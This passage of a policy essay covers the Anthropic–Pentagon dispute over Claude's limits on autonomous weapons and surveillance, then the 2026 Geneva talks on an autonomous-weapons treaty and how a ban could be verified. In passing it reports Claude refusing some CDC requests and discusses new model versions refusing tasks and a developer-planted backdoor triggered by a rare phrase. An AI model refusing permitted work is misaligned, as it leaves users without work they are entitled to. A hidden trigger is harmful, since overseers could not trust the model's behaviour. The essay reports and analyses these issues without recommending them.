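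Another argument against the limits is that they could be hard to apply in combat. Suppose a base uses an AI model to assign its guns to 200 incoming drones. The model is choosing targets, and falling debris or a missed shot could kill someone. Lawyers might disagree about whether this is "lethal autonomous warfare", and the commander would have no time to ask them. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the arrangement would resemble the 2003 order that stopped Patriot crews from firing without the Air Force's permission, except that a private company would give the permission.

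Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If seven companies each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation would need to know which model was behind each piece of software.

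### Why Anthropic insists on them

Anthropic argues that Claude is not reliable enough to select targets without human involvement, given how grave a mistake could be. In an email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the limits reflected the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, rather than second-guessing of military operations. People would ordinarily expect a manufacturer that knows a product is unsafe for a purpose to say so, and it may decline to sell the product for that purpose. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

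This reasoning supports a limit that lasts only until the technology improves, and Anthropic's offer of joint research suggests that the company accepted a temporary limit for weapons. The reasoning doesn't settle who should decide when a model is ready. Anthropic understands the model better than the Pentagon does and has a reputation to protect, but it knows less about the mission. Independent testers would be better placed to judge, but the Pentagon has cut the staff of its main testing office.

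The offer of exceptions is harder for Anthropic to defend. Anthropic maintains that its limits concern broad areas of use and that no private company should take part in operational decisions, but granting exceptions by telephone would involve it in those decisions. A fixed written exemption for supervised missile defence, like the one in Directive 3000.09, would have avoided this conflict.

The fear of a supplier's veto was most serious when Claude was the only AI model available in the classified cloud. The Pentagon can now buy from seven other suppliers, and Lin stressed that it is free to do so. The legal dispute is about what other action the Pentagon may take against a company that refuses its demands.

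### Whether the law already sets the limits

No treaty requires a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, and neither does Directive 3000.09. Parnell was therefore describing the Pentagon's intentions, which a later secretary could change. "Human involvement" may also mean only that a person sets a search area before launch, as it can in British policy.

Surveillance is a closer case, because the Constitution and several statutes restrict spying on Americans. Anthropic objects that legislators wrote these laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could study only a small part of such data, but AI could search all of it and assemble a profile of each person. A ban on unlawful surveillance would not prevent this where the purchase and the analysis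 are both legal.

The Pentagon can fairly reply that, in principle, Congress should fill such gaps, and the dispute helped prompt this year's bills on autonomous weapons. But a model can enter service in weeks, while Congress took from June to December to reach a compromise on the defence bill. In the meantime, a supplier's contract may be the only specific limit.

### Where a language model would fit

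Claude is unlikely to be used to fly small attack drones. Large language models normally run on powerful computers in data centres, so the drone would need a radio link, with the same jamming and signal delays that affect drones flown by human pilots. The small onboard programs in Ukrainian guidance modules and Russia's Molniya do one narrow job quickly and don't need a radio link.

Language models are better suited to planning and command. A model can read intelligence reports, compare them with a commander's orders, draft a list of targets and assign a drone to each. A human is in the loop if an officer approves every target. But if the software sends the list straight to the drones, the whole system selects and attacks targets by itself, even though each drone only flies to the coordinates it received. Anthropic's limit would matter most at the approval step, because removing a single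 approval screen could turn a planning tool into part of an autonomous weapon.

Claude can also help write a drone's onboard software, as the Russian freelancers' project showed. It is less clear how a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" applies to such help. An engineer might use Claude to write a navigation program for a reconnaissance drone and later copy the code into an armed one, which would fly without any connection to Claude.

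Anthropic's two limits restricted a use that the Pentagon said it did not want. They did not cover software that proposes targets for human approval, which was how the Pentagon used Maven in Iran and was already speeding up its attacks. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each proposal would have complied with the limits.

### What each side can check

Lin's order describes three kinds of safeguard on Claude, which differ in whether they could fail a soldier who needs the model.

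| Safeguard | Could it stop a task during an operation? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the contract | Not technically | The Pentagon; Anthropic cannot see the prompts |
| Behaviour learned in training | Yes, if the model has learned to refuse the task | The Pentagon, by testing each version before use |
| Monitoring in Claude Gov | No, it only records a risk score for each prompt | Not Anthropic, which has no access to the scores |

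Once Claude runs on a classified network, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Michael had warned in his memo of hidden "backdoors", but the government produced no evidence of any and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. His scenario of a company switching off its software in mid-battle therefore has little support.

The Pentagon's argument about future versions of Claude is stronger. The department cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must replace it with a newly trained model, which might refuse tasks that the old one performed. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that the department could not keep using systems "trapped in amber". In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude declined some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

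Testing can catch much of this. If a model handled 3,000 realistic military requests without a refusal, the same rule as for test flights would put its refusal rate for such requests below about 0.1%. Such tests would be much less likely to find a fault that a developer had deliberately designed to appear only in response to a rare phrase. But that danger exists with every supplier's model, including models from companies that accept any lawful use.

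Anthropic, by contrast, can forbid a use but has no reliable way of learning that the Pentagon has broken the rule. Its knowledge of military use was indirect. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, the company reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nonetheless cited the episode as a reason for distrust. An inspector with a security clearance could instead read the records of Claude's use and report only breaches of the contract, so Anthropic would not need to ask about particular operations.

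### The effect on contracts and policy

The Pentagon's standard condition is now "any lawful use." Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Companies can still publish principles about autonomous weapons, but they are much less able to make them binding on the military.

Trump's June memorandum told national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring. Agencies could probably use this clause against a supplier that insisted on its own limits, without calling it a security threat. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the same memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, a restriction that Trump's earlier directives had avoided. The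 memorandum contains no similar ban on autonomous weapons.

Companies that sell to the Pentagon have had to reconsider their use of Claude. Before Lin's first ruling, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

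That uncertainty could also affect safety. An engineer who finds that a model confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles should tell the military, and may want the contract to forbid using the model to identify vehicles until the fault is fixed. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, good intentions would not protect the engineer's company if the Pentagon treated such a restriction as a security risk. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by promising not to penalise suppliers for reporting faults, and still make the final decision about use.

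## The treaty talks in Geneva

Anthropic's limits applied only to its own customers, but a treaty could limit autonomous weapons for every state that joined it. Governments have been discussing such a treaty in Geneva since 2013. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing a text, without deciding whether it will be binding.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols set rules for particular weapons, and each binds only the states that accept it. The last protocol to ban a weapon, on blinding lasers, dates from 1995. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

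CCW members decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met the following May. In 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block the opening of negotiations or the adoption of a protocol. A text that survives tends to be one that the least willing state can accept. A Red Cross adviser quoted in a Chinese article on Huxiu suggests one reason a state might block a protocol it could simply decline to join. The adviser said that treaties such as those on landmines and cluster munitions work by setting a norm, which even states that have not signed then hesitate to violate.

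### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 paper for the group. They argued that most people would reject a machine that used force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack either. By that test, the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced did not have meaningful control, even though they were in the loop.

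The phrase let diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. The United States preferred "judgment" to "control". By 2025 the experts' draft had combined the two in "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegates spent much of that year debating what the new wording meant, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

### The Red Cross proposal, applied to one mission

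Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting how armed forces use the rest. Many states support something similar.

Suppose a brigade wants to send four loitering munitions to find and attack tanks in a wood. Infantry are camped beside the tanks, and there is a village two kilometres away.

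| Rule | What it would mean for the brigade |
|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | The commander must be able to foresee what the drones will attack in this wood and this weather. If testers tried the software only in open desert, the drones stay on the ground. |
| No targeting of people | The drones may search for tanks but not for the infantry. |
| Limited targets | The drones may attack tanks, but not a civilian bus that the enemy has borrowed to move troops. |
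| Limited area | The search covers the wood and stops well short of the village. |
| Limited duration | The search ends after, say, 15 minutes. |
| Limited number of attacks | The brigade may set a maximum of four, and no further drones launch by themselves. |
| Supervision | An operator watches and can stop the attack. If jamming cuts the link, the drones break off. |

The limits on area and duration multiply each other's effect. If two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, a drone searching 25 square kilometres for an hour will encounter about 50 of them, while one searching four square kilometres for 15 minutes will encounter about two. If its software mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for tanks, the expected number of false detections falls from 2.5 to 0.1.

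In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, which can stop being so before the drone arrives. A bus that had been carrying soldiers, for example, may be carrying schoolchildren again by then. The rule would have prohibited the strike in Zaporizhzhia, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. A prosecutor would therefore not need to disprove a claim that army vehicles refuelled there.

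Armed forces would give up more under the ban on targeting people. The ICRC's proposed wording covers any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words the 1997 landmine treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. It would rule out sentry guns that fire on infantry by themselves, and also Ukraine's reported Terminator mode if that software really attacked anything in the area. An army with too few soldiers to hold its trenches would lose a useful defence. The ICRC replies that in almost any realistic battle it can imagine, such a weapon would be likely to attack civilians, the wounded or people trying to surrender. The ban would not give tank crews the same protection, and they may die when a drone attacks their vehicle, because the proposal limits how a machine chooses its targets more than whom the attack may kill.

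### What the experts' report lost

The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contained most of these restrictions. It called for limits on target types and on the duration, area and number of attacks, and for a human to assess the legal obligations. It also stated that a weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. A British officer who programmed a search area in advance would thus be using an autonomous weapon, though British policy might treat the same settings as sufficient human involvement.

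The draft's supervision requirements were weaker than the brigade's table suggests. States were to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon could destroy or disable itself. A drone with a timer and no radio link could satisfy that clause. Most of the measures also used "should" rather than "must".

By July 2026, according to the ICRC, the draft no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature. It still required the weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August the ICRC urged states to keep these requirements, which it considered essential for meaningful human control.

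The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Three weeks later The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had cut several safeguards on the last day. Its evidence was three people familiar with the talks and documents that it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). iFeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, lists what they removed:

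- the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- the requirement to consider ethics when using AI weapons
- the requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack

The session was closed, with cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. Small delegations could not keep up with the edits. The editing lasted about 15 hours, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that also summarised the Post's report.

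The December text did not require a person to approve each target, so coverage that described the third deletion as the removal of the "human in the loop" may overstate what the draft contained. The closest clause called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, and a commander might have done that before launch. Unless the July draft went further, the deleted rule would have allowed a drone to select a tank to attack without a person approving that target. Deleting "predictable" and "reliable" may matter more, because all the other limits depend on knowing how the weapon will behave.

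The American position in Geneva also differs from American policy. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, realistic testing and technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The Pentagon may object to being bound by international rules rather than to their content, or it may not want to commit to standards that it is rewriting.

The report includes an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology that work together and are "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with deadly results, without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the agreed elements a significant diplomatic breakthrough but finds the description very broad. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new wording requires only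 that they operate together, so a distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can feed data into an attack. States would then have to decide whether that sensor needs a legal review.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference, which CCW members hold about every five years, opened on 16 November 2026 with two proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

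Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome and Russia's part in it. The text changed as follows.

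| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol", "instrument" or "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
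| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after "protocol" had been removed. Its head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report.

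According to Jurist's account of the final document, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and members will decide. Both steps require consensus.

The loss of "protocol" mattered more than the loss of "negotiate", because diplomats also use "elaborate" for writing binding treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, which could turn out to be a set of voluntary guidelines.

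### Why states wanted or opposed a treaty

The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Jurist and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). When it voted against an earlier General Assembly resolution on military AI, it warned of a drift towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both countries are also developing the weapons and would like to remain free to do so as they choose.

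States that want a treaty reply that existing law was written without automated targeting decisions in mind. Their case is strongest where the present rules leave room for disagreement. Humanitarian law requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but it sets no maximum search time and does not settle whether software may verify a target. Repeating the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers would add little, but a treaty would change what armies may do if it limited targets to military objectives by nature.

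Support has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, 66 of them CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition. During the Review Conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiations is a weak commitment, and the 98 states do not all want the same rules. Britain, for example, did not join the 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate.

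The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni said the coming work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states could regulate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would preserve the two-part structure, although the mandate no longer contains the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

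The new mandate is a small step forward. Since 2023 the experts' task had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They must now write the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided. If Thöni had insisted on the word "negotiate", there would probably have been no mandate at all, and the treaty's supporters would have had a stronger reason to pursue it in another forum.

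### Could anyone verify a ban?

Limits on drone autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which inspectors can count. Two physically identical drones may differ only in a setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval and lets the other attack by itself. A state could show inspectors the first setting and use the second in war. A software update could also add an autonomous mode overnight to a drone that had none.

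Governments worry that they would obey a ban while an enemy cheated. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, according to BTW Media. Each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, but if both break it, both end up worse off than if they had kept it. The same fear has already weakened the treaty banning landmines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and early 2026 because Russia, which never joined, threatened them.

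One response is to regulate every weapon that *could* attack by itself. The September report's word "capable" suggests this approach, because it would cover a drone with an autonomous mode whichever setting its operator chose. Inspectors would then not need to know the setting. But the rules would apply to an enormous number of weapons, including Patriot batteries and perhaps any drone with a camera and a good enough computer. States might accept light rules for such a broad group, such as testing and record-keeping, but they would not accept a ban.

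A ban on targeting people would also be hard to check by reading a drone's code. The standard version of YOLOv5, the image-recognition network reportedly used in Russian drones, recognises people as well as cars and lorries because its developers trained it on everyday photographs. An inspector who found the category "person" in a drone's software would not know whether the drone was meant to target people or avoid them.

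Rules on use are easier to enforce, because investigators can examine particular attacks. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed records of every engagement. Applied to the brigade's mission, the method would work like this:

1. At launch, the brigade saves the search area, the time limit, the target profile and the supervision setting. It later adds any video and operator commands.
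2. A computer calculates a "hash" of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file.
3. The state sends only the hash to an international body, which learns nothing about the operation.
4. If someone later alleges an unlawful attack, the state hands over the file. Investigators recalculate the hash, and a mismatch shows that somebody has changed the record.

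The launch settings stay on the ground, so this part would work even if the drone had no link and destroyed itself. But a matching hash only shows that nobody has altered the file since the state submitted the hash, not that the file was accurate to begin with. A state could also refuse to cooperate or record nothing. Investigators would still need wreckage and witnesses to check the file against. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine learned a good deal from unexploded drones without Russia's help.

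Supporters of a treaty also point out that states accept other rules of war without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have not used such lasers against each other's soldiers on any large scale, though the lasers offered little military advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention is a worse precedent for their argument. It has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Autonomy is more tempting than blinding lasers because it helps drones get through jamming, so a total ban would invite cheating. A treaty that let autonomous drones attack tanks in a limited area would leave armies much of the military benefit and give them less reason to cheat.

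### The route through the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Because the resolution did not specify a binding instrument and left the negotiations to the CCW, the vote does not show that 163 states would join a treaty process outside the CCW.

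The Assembly can start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished text, but it cannot impose a weapons treaty on states that do not join. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

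States can also negotiate outside the UN. Canada led the process that produced the landmine ban in 1997, after CCW members had agreed only to restrict mines, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Either route would let supporters write the Red Cross's two prohibitions into a treaty without American or Russian consent. Ukraine would find such a treaty hard to accept if Russia stayed out.

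A treaty's effect on states that stayed out would depend on the norm that the Red Cross adviser described. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but made almost no use of anti-personnel mines for decades. In 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. The norm restrained the United States for a long time but failed when an ally was losing ground to a larger army, which is also when the pressure to let drones choose their own targets is greatest.

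A non-binding declaration would be easier to write, but at the summit in Spain the United States and China both declined to support even a voluntary statement on military AI. The treaty's supporters can use the next two years in Geneva to settle its wording. If Russia or the United States blocks the text in 2028, they can then take it to the Assembly, as the backers of the Arms Trade Treaty did.
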